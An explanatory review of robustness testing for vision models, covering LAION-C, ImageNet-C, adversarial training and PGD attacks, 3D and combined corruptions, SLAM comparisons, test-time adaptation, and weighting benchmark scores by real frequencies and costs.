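CLIP and similar models may have been trained on the same kinds of corruption used to test them, so the *LAION-C* benchmark uses distortions that should be rare even on the web.

The new benchmark's developers searched LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. They also measured FID, a distance between two sets of images based on features extracted by a network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new benchmark.

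That benchmark applies six artificial distortions at five strengths:

- mosaic, which replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour
- glitched, which shifts parts of the image sideways and displaces the colours
- vertical lines, which redraws the image in short strokes
- geometric shapes, which covers the image with squares, circles and stars
- stickers, which covers it with small patches of other photographs
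- luminance checkerboard, which makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker

The networks choose between 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The developers deliberately made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. This choice partly explains a low average accuracy, so the gap between that average and clean accuracy can't be compared directly with the gap on ImageNet-C.

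| Model or observer | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION-2B | 57.3% |
| Best human scores | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The best networks match or outperform people, but the 19 participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. The networks' advantage also comes mainly from the shapes, stickers and checkerboard. On mosaics and glitched images, the best person was still slightly ahead of the best network. At the highest strength, stickers cover almost 92% of the object, and the developers suspect that networks then use what is left of the background. Relying on the background can give the right answer in a benchmark, but it would be unreliable if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

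In a further experiment, fine-tuning ViT-H on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 99.8% to 99.2%. The experiment was meant to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. It also shows that a network can improve greatly on a distortion it has trained on without any evidence that it has become more robust to others. For shapes and stickers, the paper's detailed scores before fine-tuning do not match its summary, so the size of the gain on those two is uncertain.

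None of this proves that exposure to similar corruptions in training explains web-trained models' ImageNet-C scores. The new distortions may be harder because they destroy more of the image, and stronger distortions would also increase the FID. Finding similar corruptions in the training data also doesn't show how much they helped.

The figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check of the exposure argument. If web-trained networks were good only at familiar corruptions, they should be less accurate on the stranger ones in ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ than on ImageNet-C. Of the ten networks pretrained on LAION-2B or WIT-400M, eight are more accurate on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, by up to 4.9 points, and the other two are less accurate by at most 0.3. ResNet-50 is about equally accurate on both. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't rule out exposure, since some of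 the stranger patterns may be on the web too.

ImageNet-C also remains useful for comparing networks. Across 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's $\tau$) is 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks rank about 83% of pairs of networks in the same order. The other 17% could easily include the two networks that a developer is choosing between.

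A proper test of prior exposure would compare the same architecture trained on two web collections of equal size, one with corrupted images removed. Without such a test, a high ImageNet-C score from a web-trained model is good evidence that it handles those 15 corruptions, but much weaker evidence that it handles unfamiliar ones.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published comparable LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026. Those models may be much more robust, but their developers keep most of the training data secret, so even a very high score would be hard to interpret.

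## Why have attacks been studied more than natural image changes?

The most likely reason is that attack research starts with a well-defined problem. Researchers set a limit on how much an image may be changed, and an optimisation procedure can then search for the worst change within that limit. Researchers who study a natural change such as fog first have to decide what kinds of fog to test. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation, for example by asking researchers why they chose their topics, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the imbalance exists.

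### The evidence for an imbalance

Nearly half of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues excluded were only about attacks, even though the search terms did not mention attacks. These papers matched the search because research on attacks and research on natural image changes both use the word "robust". Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, had already noticed that some authors shorten "adversarial robustness" to "robustness".

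If the reviewers excluded more than about 106 papers, the attack-only papers outnumber the 53 studies they kept. They presumably excluded well over 106, since they describe attack-only studies as significantly more widespread.

This is good evidence of an imbalance in the peer-reviewed vision papers in one database up to July 2021, but it doesn't give a ratio for the whole field. The search could have missed papers of both kinds that don't use the word "robust". Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so the imbalance may have grown or shrunk since then.

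### How to search for the worst change

An attack researcher usually starts with a bound $b$ on the $L_p$ norm of the change $\delta$. If the bound is small enough, the right answer stays the same, so researchers don't have to debate whether each altered image is a fair test. Finding the worst $\delta$ is then an optimisation problem, and the main tool for solving it is the gradient, which is already used to train neural networks. In training, gradients give the response of $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer, to a small change in each weight. The same calculation also gives the response of $L$ to a small change in each pixel.

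Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as a widely used benchmark for evaluating security, repeats this calculation:

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_b\big[\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}),y)\big)\big].$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the penalty. The projection $\Pi_b$ then pulls back any value that has moved further than $b$. A quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $b$. In attack training, developers use a search like this to alter the training images and teach the network the right answers for them.

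A similar search for the most harmful fog would usually just return the thickest fog that the researcher had decided to allow.

An attack search such as PGD can miss harmful changes that a better search would find, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write in *RobustBench* that such missed changes often made networks look more robust than they were. Their leaderboard therefore tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, and black-box attacks, which do not. In an earlier large study, robustness measured with AutoAttack was almost always lower than the original publications had reported. Developers could still tune a defence to AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular defences.

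Two papers that use the same attack suite, dataset and perturbation bound can report directly comparable accuracies without the reference network that mean corruption error requires. Scores at different bounds are still not comparable.

### Salt and pepper

Drenkow and colleagues use salt-and-pepper noise to show that an $L_p$ bound describes natural image changes poorly. This noise turns scattered pixels black or white and can come from faulty conversion of an analogue signal.

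Suppose a low-contrast photograph has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, giving 150,528 values, all close to mid-grey, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise sets 1% of them, about 1,505, to 0 or 1, so each of these changes by about 0.5. That is roughly 32 times a common bound for ImageNet, $L_\infty\leq 4/255$, or about 0.016. Changing a single value by 0.5 would exceed the bound by the same factor. The noise would leave coloured specks on about 3% of the pixels, and people would still recognise the picture.

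The comparison changes with the norm. The noise has an $L_2$ norm of 19.4, about three times the 6.1 of an attack that changes every value by 4/255. But the noise changes each value by only 0.005 on average, less than a third as much as the attack does.

The numerical size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small network, to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. It kept 79% of its clean accuracy under their salt-and-pepper noise but only 2% under a single-step white-box attack that changed no pixel value by more than 5% of the brightness range.

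### Does resistance to attacks carry over to corruptions?

Laugros and colleagues then compared networks trained in different ways on ten common image changes, including noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast. The table gives the networks' robustness scores, calculated as accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | Mean of all ten | Single-step white-box attack |
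|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| PGD attacks | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| All ten common changes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, because attack training left the mean at 0.85 and training on common changes gave no protection from attacks. The table supports the second point, but the mean stayed the same because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Attack training made models considerably more robust to noise and blur, and less robust to changes in contrast and brightness. The mean would have been higher if the test set had included more kinds of noise, and lower if it had included more lighting changes.

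In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training could strongly reduce robustness to the corruptions in ImageNet-C, especially fog and contrast. They noted that two earlier studies on smaller images had found the opposite.

The strength of the training attacks explains part of the disagreement. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier comparisons used published networks without adjusting the bound on attack size. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several bounds and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. Standard training gave 74.6% accuracy. Attack training gave 73.8% at the usual bound of 8/255, but 82.7% at 1/255. At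 the larger bound, the network loses so much clean accuracy that its accuracy on corrupted images falls too.

Choosing a good bound helped much less with larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best attack-trained network reached 48.4% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for standard training. Even on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell on images with fog or contrast changes.

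Part of the gain on noise has a mathematical explanation. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Ford and colleagues showing that if a network makes some errors under Gaussian noise, some much smaller changes to the original images must also cause errors. Training that removes the errors from these smaller changes should therefore also reduce errors under noise.

A developer could also just add Gaussian noise to the training images. In an image with $d$ values, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always has an $L_2$ length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so this approach minimises an average penalty at one distance from the image. Attack training minimises the worst penalty anywhere within the bound:

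$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt d}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\quad\text{compared with}\quad\max_{\|\delta\|_2\leq b}L(f(x+\delta),y).$$

Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images did best at about the noise level it had seen and worse at lower levels. It scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding noise to only half the training images largely fixed the weakness at lower levels and raised the score to 85.0%, above the 83.4% of their best network trained with plain $L_p$ attacks. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the comparison favours noise training. Still, a developer who only cares about corruptions may not need to train with attacks.

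### Attacks on images that are already corrupted

An attacker may also target images already altered by fog or other natural changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 attack-trained networks against such attacks in *OODRobustBench*, published in 2024 by the machine-learning conference ICML. They attacked the networks on the 15 standard corruptions at five severities and on four natural variants of each dataset, such as newly collected photographs or artistic renderings.

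On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was on average 27 percentage points lower on these shifted images than on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 18 points, but it was 30 in fog and 32 with altered contrast. For most shifts, accuracy under attack on the shifted images rose almost linearly with that on the original ones. The slope for fog on ImageNet was only about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the original images corresponded to a gain of about one point in fog.

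Li and colleagues extended these lines to an imaginary network with perfect resistance on the original images and predicted that it would average only 43% under attack on shifted ImageNet images. This forecast is rough because no existing network is close to perfect resistance and the straight line fits poorly for noise, fog and contrast. It also depends on training methods staying broadly the same.

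They also tested networks designed to withstand corruptions. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. CARD-Deck led RobustBench's corruption ranking, and PLAT is a perceptual form of attack training that Kireev and colleagues developed to improve robustness to corruptions.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
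| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18 with ordinary attack training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| Most attack-resistant network listed | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% |

PLAT's result is the most informative because it shows that a form of attack training can improve accuracy on corrupted images while leaving a network with almost no resistance to standard attacks. The networks differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of each method. But it does show that a good corruption score is not evidence of resistance to attacks.

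Some newer papers on adversarial training test both attacks and image corruptions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) measures accuracy on corrupted images, then attacks images at the highest corruption severity. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-C, where its method beats two others by 0.42 and 0.79 points. These gains are very small compared with the losses that Li and colleagues measured, and two papers are too few to show how common such tests have become.

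### Shifts in the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in 2022 that attack training can also make a network rely more on backgrounds, which leaves it vulnerable to a different kind of shift. If most photographs of water birds in the training set show water, a network that relies on the background will fail on a duck in a field.

Suppose, for example, that a bird's shape gives a signal of +1 or −1 and the background gives a signal of +3 or −3. An attack that can move each signal by 0.8 towards the wrong class leaves 0.2 of the shape signal and 2.2 of the background signal. The background signal goes from three times as strong as the shape signal to eleven times as strong, so a network trained on attacked images is more likely to rely on the background.

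Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that $L_\infty$ perturbations can also reduce reliance on the background when it matches the label only moderately often. When the match was very strong, the perturbations could still help if the true feature was easier to distinguish than the background. The experiments used a linear classifier on artificial data with two features, and did not test fog or blur. The results are a reason not to expect a single answer about transfer, but they can't be used to predict what attack training would do to a particular image classifier.

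### When the worst case is the right test

Average performance on randomly changed images is a poor measure of safety when an attacker chooses the change. If one sticker design in a million fools a sign classifier, a random sticker is almost harmless, but an attacker only needs to find that one. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter can keep submitting altered copies until one gets through.

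How strong the test should be depends on what the attacker can see. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, consider black-box attacks more realistic than white-box attacks against deployed systems. The ResNet-18 that kept 2% of its accuracy under a white-box attack kept 68% when Laugros and colleagues computed the same kind of attack on a different network. An attacker who can query the real system may reduce accuracy further, so 68% is not a safe estimate.

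Jiang and colleagues also warn that defences tuned to fixed attacks often fail against new ones. Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this, since resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks had almost no correlation with resistance to attacks that slightly warp the image. For high-risk systems, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend working out who might attack and how, then running white-box and black-box tests before deployment.

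Drenkow and colleagues want researchers to understand performance on natural images before they concentrate on attacks, because systems in use are more likely to encounter corruptions. They also write in their abstract that corruptions reduce performance about as much as attacks do, but in their results section they describe most corruptions as less severe. Likelihood is therefore the stronger argument, but how likely each problem is depends on the system. Nobody gains much by fooling a camera that counts deer, so its developers should first test it in darkness and rain. Some people want content filters to fail, so developers need to test these filters against attacks as well as on blurred and compressed images.

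## How do the tested image changes differ from those met in use?

On a misty morning, fog, dim light and a wet lens may all degrade a wildlife camera's images at once. Distant trees fade more than near ones, and the fog thins as the sun comes up. ImageNet-C tests fog on its own, at fixed strengths, with a filter that ignores distance. Fog counts for one fifteenth of the score, however foggy the camera's location is. These simplifications make tests easier to run and repeat, but they do the most harm when they change which model scores best, because developers often use such scores to choose a model.

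### Do simulated changes predict results on real photographs?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They compared the 78 standard networks that set their baseline for effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) with 86 networks designed to be robust and 30 trained on much more data. (The three groups add up to 194, and the main text doesn't explain the other ten.)

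Some of the tests alter existing images, using 38 corruptions, style transfer or attacks. Seven others contain only unmodified images. For example, ImageNetV2 is a newly collected reproduction of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. People are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so unreadable images can't explain why a network does worse on ImageNetV2.

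Corruption tests do not seem to measure robustness in general. The correlation between networks' effective robustness to corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Comparisons with the other natural test sets led to similar conclusions. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 times as much data as usual showed no gain.

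However, ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of ordinary photographs, not foggy or blurred ones, so a network could handle real fog very well and still do no better on it. The study is strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of robustness to every kind of change, but it doesn't test whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog.

The low correlation also applies to an average over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, better predicted results on newly collected datasets. But training on those two corruptions didn't make networks much more robust on those datasets, so the link may not be causal. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

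*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), whose lead author also created ImageNet-C, made a more direct comparison using real blur. The researchers searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. The paper reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and concludes that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness. That conclusion is too broad for evidence about blur alone. A results table in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the same photographs, shows that varied data augmentation helped with simulated corruptions, real blur and artistic renditions of objects, but not on two other test sets.

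Results for real weather are more mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They applied the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and compared the networks' scores with those on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The score was the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

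| Simulated change | Real photographs | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to the real condition it represents. The results for fog and night are a good reason to photograph real bad conditions, although Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the average that researchers don't need to.

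Agnihotri and colleagues' correlation of 0.759 is compatible with Taori and colleagues' 0.24 because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, and a network that is better at segmenting streets in general will tend to score higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues first removed the part of the scores that clean accuracy predicts. The raw correlation is useful for choosing a network for a car, where overall performance is what matters, but it is weaker evidence that the simulations reproduce the specific difficulties of bad weather.

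### Flat filters and depth

One reason for the poor match in fog may be that real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use a standard optical model that includes this effect. If $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, and $d(x)$ is the distance to the object at that pixel, the foggy image is

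$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means thicker fog. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre, a deer 10 metres away keeps about 61% of its original contrast, but one 60 metres away keeps only 5%. A filter that gave both deer the average, 33%, would make the near one too hard to see and the far one too easy.

The same applies to blur and light. When a camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than distant ones. Kar and colleagues imitate this by turning the photograph into a 3D point cloud, rendering it from several positions along a simulated camera path, and combining the views. To simulate poor focus, they divide the scene into layers by distance and blur each by a different amount. They can also add a flash at the camera's position or lamps that cast shadows.

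The full 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) set has 20 corruptions. ImageNet-3DCC applies 12 of them, at five severities, to ImageNet photographs. The photographs have no depth measurements, so a separate network estimates the depth of each pixel. On indoor scenes with known depth, a model's errors under corruptions made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors under those made with true depth.

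Broad trends on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C are similar, but some methods compare differently on the two benchmarks. For example, adversarial noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally well on ImageNet-3DCC.

Kar and colleagues lacked enough labelled photographs of real corruptions to check how realistic theirs were, so they made 200 images with focus effects in Adobe After Effects, a professional visual-effects program. A network's errors on these images correlated at 0.80 with its errors on the new focus corruptions, and less strongly with its errors on the older flat blur. This shows that the simpler simulation resembles a more elaborate one, at least for focus, but the test didn't include real photographs.

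ImageNet-3DCC leaves out many common conditions. It has no rain or snow, and its fog is equally dense everywhere. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing navigation systems, varies fog density across the scene. ImageNet-3DCC also lacks the full 3D set's natural occlusion, such as a plant in front of a fridge, because this requires a labelled three-dimensional model of the scene, which an ordinary photograph doesn't provide. All its images are separate stills. Even for the video-compression corruptions, Kar and colleagues make a short artificial video and keep only one frame.

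### Can simulations pick the right navigation system?

More realistic corruptions are worth the extra work if they lead to better choices. In *Failure or Drift?* (August 2026), Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper tested whether they do for monocular SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping with one camera), in which a system works out the camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings.

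The comparison covered three systems. ORB-SLAM2 tracks hand-designed visual landmarks. DPVO tracks small image patches using a trained network, but cannot correct the whole path when the camera returns to an earlier place. DROID-SLAM uses trained features across the whole image and repeatedly adjusts the entire path. The error is the root-mean-square distance in metres between the estimated and true paths, after they are aligned as closely as possible.

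The researchers made 115 altered versions of one driving video, using flat filters, depth-aware corruptions and combinations of two effects. Which of the two trained systems did better depended heavily on the type of alteration. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with flat filters, but DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 with depth-aware corruptions and in 14 of 15 with combinations.

They then compared the combined corruptions, averaged over severity, with real recordings from 4Seasons, a collection of drives in different weather and light.

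| Simulation | Real recording | Better system in simulation | Better system in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with altered contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
| Fog with altered contrast | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
| Altered brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

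DROID-SLAM did better in the rain, fog and lighting simulations. It also did better in the real recordings matched to rain and fog, but not in the evening recording matched to lighting. This is thin evidence that simulation predicts which system will do better in real conditions, because a developer who always chose DROID-SLAM without testing would also have been right two times out of three. The real recording matched to fog was made in winter, not in fog. Each result comes from a single run, and the real recordings follow different routes from the simulated one. Even in clean videos, DPVO did much better on one route and DROID-SLAM did better on another, so the evening result may be due more to the route than the light.

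Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast was too simple to represent an evening, which also involves camera noise, automatic exposure and headlights. But DROID-SLAM also did better in their depth-aware simulation of low light, at every severity they could compare. Only the simplest tests, which changed brightness alone or contrast alone, matched the real evening in favouring DPVO. A more physically detailed simulation doesn't guarantee a better choice of system, and the only reliable check is to compare with recordings of the real condition.

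### One change at a time

Brightness and contrast also show why testing corruptions separately can mislead. DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM at every tested severity when either corruption was applied alone, but DROID-SLAM did better at all five severities when the two were combined.

In *Robustness Assessment for Image Classification Systems to Combined Common Corruptions*, Wang, Lu and Cheng (2026) search for the combination of corruption strengths at which an image classifier's answer changes. They treat each corruption's strength as a separate direction from the clean image, and measure the distance to the nearest failure and the average distance to failure. They find that less image degradation can cause a mistake when corruptions occur together. Separate scores for fog and noise at fixed severities could easily miss such a failure.

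Testing every combination of corruptions quickly becomes impractical. ImageNet-C has 75 test conditions. Pairs of its corruptions would give 2,625, and groups of three 56,875, even ignoring their order. Many of these combinations are also unlikely to occur. Noise and motion blur often occur together in low light, so that pair is much more worth testing than, say, frost with zoom blur. The causal model of image formation can help to identify likely combinations.

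### Changes over time

A network with fixed weights that classifies each image separately gives the same answers whatever order the images come in, so whether fog arrives gradually or suddenly doesn't affect its answer for any given image. The timing of changes can affect systems that carry information from one image to the next, such as SLAM, and networks that keep adjusting themselves during use.

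The second kind uses test-time adaptation. The network has no labels for the new images, so one common method changes the network's weights to make its answers more confident. This can help the network adjust to a new condition, but it may also make its wrong answers more confident. Researchers used to test such methods on one corruption at a time, but later joined the 15 ImageNet-C sets at the highest severity into one sequence of 750,000 images, with abrupt changes from one corruption to the next.

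Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, designed Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test adaptation for longer and with smoother changes. Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. As one weakens, the other strengthens, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. One run has 7.5 million images.

Press and colleagues kept the difficulty of each run nearly constant to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every ordered pair of corruptions and every combination of strengths. With 210 ordered pairs and 21 strengths per corruption, this took about 463 million images. They then chose paths from one corruption to the next along which the network's accuracy stayed close to 34%, 17% or 2%. Each difficulty level has nine runs, with three speeds and three orders of corruptions.

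The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-50 on the older sequence and on CCC's middle difficulty level.

| Method | Older sequence | CCC, middle difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did very well on the older sequence but was almost useless on the longer one. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that did not adapt. The exception, EATA, adds a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values, but with a vision transformer it also fell below the unadapted network, at 38.5% against 42.0%. RDumb, which restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, did better than every earlier method in the main comparison. This suggests that shorter tests had made progress in this field look greater than it was.

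CCC is more realistic than ImageNet-C because it is longer and changes gradually, but it uses the same flat filters. Its consecutive images show unrelated objects, whereas a real camera usually keeps seeing much the same scene. Its difficulty stays nearly constant, which is good for an experiment, but real weather often gets easier or harder to handle. The corruptions also come in random order, which doesn't reflect which conditions usually follow each other.

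Researchers still use CCC. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes it among four long-term tests, one of which repeats the same four corruptions 20 times. *RDumb++* (2026) uses CCC with one million images per run, less than a seventh of the original length. Shorter runs save computing time but could miss failures that appear only later.

Applying a corruption separately to each video frame can make the video flicker. *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, for example, can turn daytime videos into night scenes one frame at a time. A navigation system that fails on such a video may be reacting to flicker rather than darkness.

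### Severity is a weak guide to difficulty

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) examines whether more severe corruptions are harder for vision-language models, as testers usually assume. The benchmark has 49 kinds of image change. Forty-two come in low, medium and high strengths, and seven, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off, which gives 133 altered settings. The March 2026 preprint covers 11 models, and the later conference version covers 15 from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini.

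The models answer multiple-choice questions from two collections. In the preprint's main comparison of nine models, scores on MMBench fell by only 1.6 percentage points when brightness was strongly reduced, but by 8.1 points under mild frosted-glass blur. The largest loss was 34 points, and the worst changes generally involved resampling or stretching the image. The benchmark uses a fifth of MMBench, or 869 questions, so one percentage point is about nine questions. A loss of 1.6 points for a single model could be largely chance, but an average loss of 8.1 points across nine models is too large to dismiss as chance.

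Severity levels aren't comparable across kinds of change, so the comparison between blur and brightness doesn't by itself show that stronger changes are easier. Comparing strengths of the same corruption gives better evidence. Glass blur did the most damage at low strength and the least at high strength, and Saxena and colleagues found many other cases where damage did not rise steadily with severity. In Thomas and colleagues' tests with simulated rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the lowest severity to 87.9 at the highest. So a test at the highest severity can't replace tests at lower ones, and an operator can't tell from how an image looks whether a model will perform well on it.

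Many vision-language models divide an image into patches. Darkening the image leaves its parts in place, but Saxena and colleagues suspect that moving small parts disrupts the patches. They did not test this explanation by changing the models' architecture.

Some of the drops in score may not reflect a lack of robustness. Turning the image upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Such changes can alter the right answer to a question about what is on top or what colour a car is, so a model that describes the altered image correctly would be marked wrong.

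The choice of questions also affects the results. Removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, the other collection. Models can answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone, so a small loss on altered images there is weak evidence that they still interpret the images well. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly higher on altered MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones.

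The finding about resampling may matter more in use than any result about weather, because fog is occasional but software may resize every image it receives. A poor resizing setting could then reduce accuracy all the time.

### Equal weights, real frequencies and costs

A benchmark average always involves a judgement about which conditions matter. In ImageNet-C, blur counts for four fifteenths of the score because the test has four kinds of blur, while fog counts for one fifteenth. In VLM-RobustBench, changes of colour and tone make up 30 of the 133 settings and weather makes up 15. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance their types of corruption either. These proportions reflect what the designers included, not how often a camera meets each condition. An average over five severity levels likewise gives thick fog as much weight as light mist, however often each occurs.

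Suppose model A classifies 80% of noisy images and 40% of foggy images correctly, and model B manages 55% and 60%. With equal weights, A wins by 60% to 57.5%. If fog is three times as common as noise where the models will work, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and B wins:

$$A:\ 0.25\times 80+0.75\times 40=50,\qquad B:\ 0.25\times 55+0.75\times 60=58.75.$$

The two models are equally accurate when the altered images include five foggy ones for every four noisy ones. A developer choosing between them only needs to know whether the ratio of foggy to noisy images at the location is higher or lower than that.

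Costs can change the choice again. If $p_c$ is the share of images with condition $c$, $k_c$ is the cost of a mistake in that condition, and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy, the expected cost per image is

$$\sum_c p_c\,k_c\,(1-a_c).$$

If fog and noise are equally common but mistakes in fog are three times as harmful, B is again better, with an expected harm of 0.825 against A's 1.0. If fog is three times as common but mistakes in noise are three times as harmful, the two effects cancel out and A is better. The weights therefore need to reflect how harmful mistakes are in each condition as well as how common the condition is.

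The calculation should also include clean images. If only 2% of all images are altered, B's advantage of 8.75 points under the fog-heavy weights adds less than 0.2 points to its overall accuracy. Slightly higher accuracy on clean images could then put A ahead overall.

The harm a mistake does also depends on whether it is detected. ORB-SLAM2 produced a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts on altered videos, and in none of those with snow or Gaussian noise. The two trained systems always produced a path, but their errors often exceeded 100 metres under depth-aware and combined corruptions. A vehicle can switch to another sensor if it detects that it has lost its position, but it may keep driving if it is given a wrong position without warning. An average of position errors can't include the runs that produced no path, so Thomas and colleagues report those separately.

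Realistic weights require data on how often each condition occurs. Drenkow and colleagues note that the true frequencies are usually unknown, but that developers can check their assumptions using information recorded with the images, such as time, place and camera settings. Weather records could also help if the test uses the same units, which the usual severity scale does not. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* sets the strength of its simulated rain in millimetres per hour, so a tester could weight each level by how often rain that heavy falls along a route.

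A few hundred images can be enough to choose between A and B. Suppose a developer checks 400 altered images from independent occasions and finds that 75% are foggy and the rest noisy. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the share of fog is almost certainly above the five ninths at which B becomes more accurate than A. But 400 frames from a single misty morning would show little about how common fog is in general, so the developer would need to sample many days and seasons.

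## What do reviews of medical imaging and other applied fields add?

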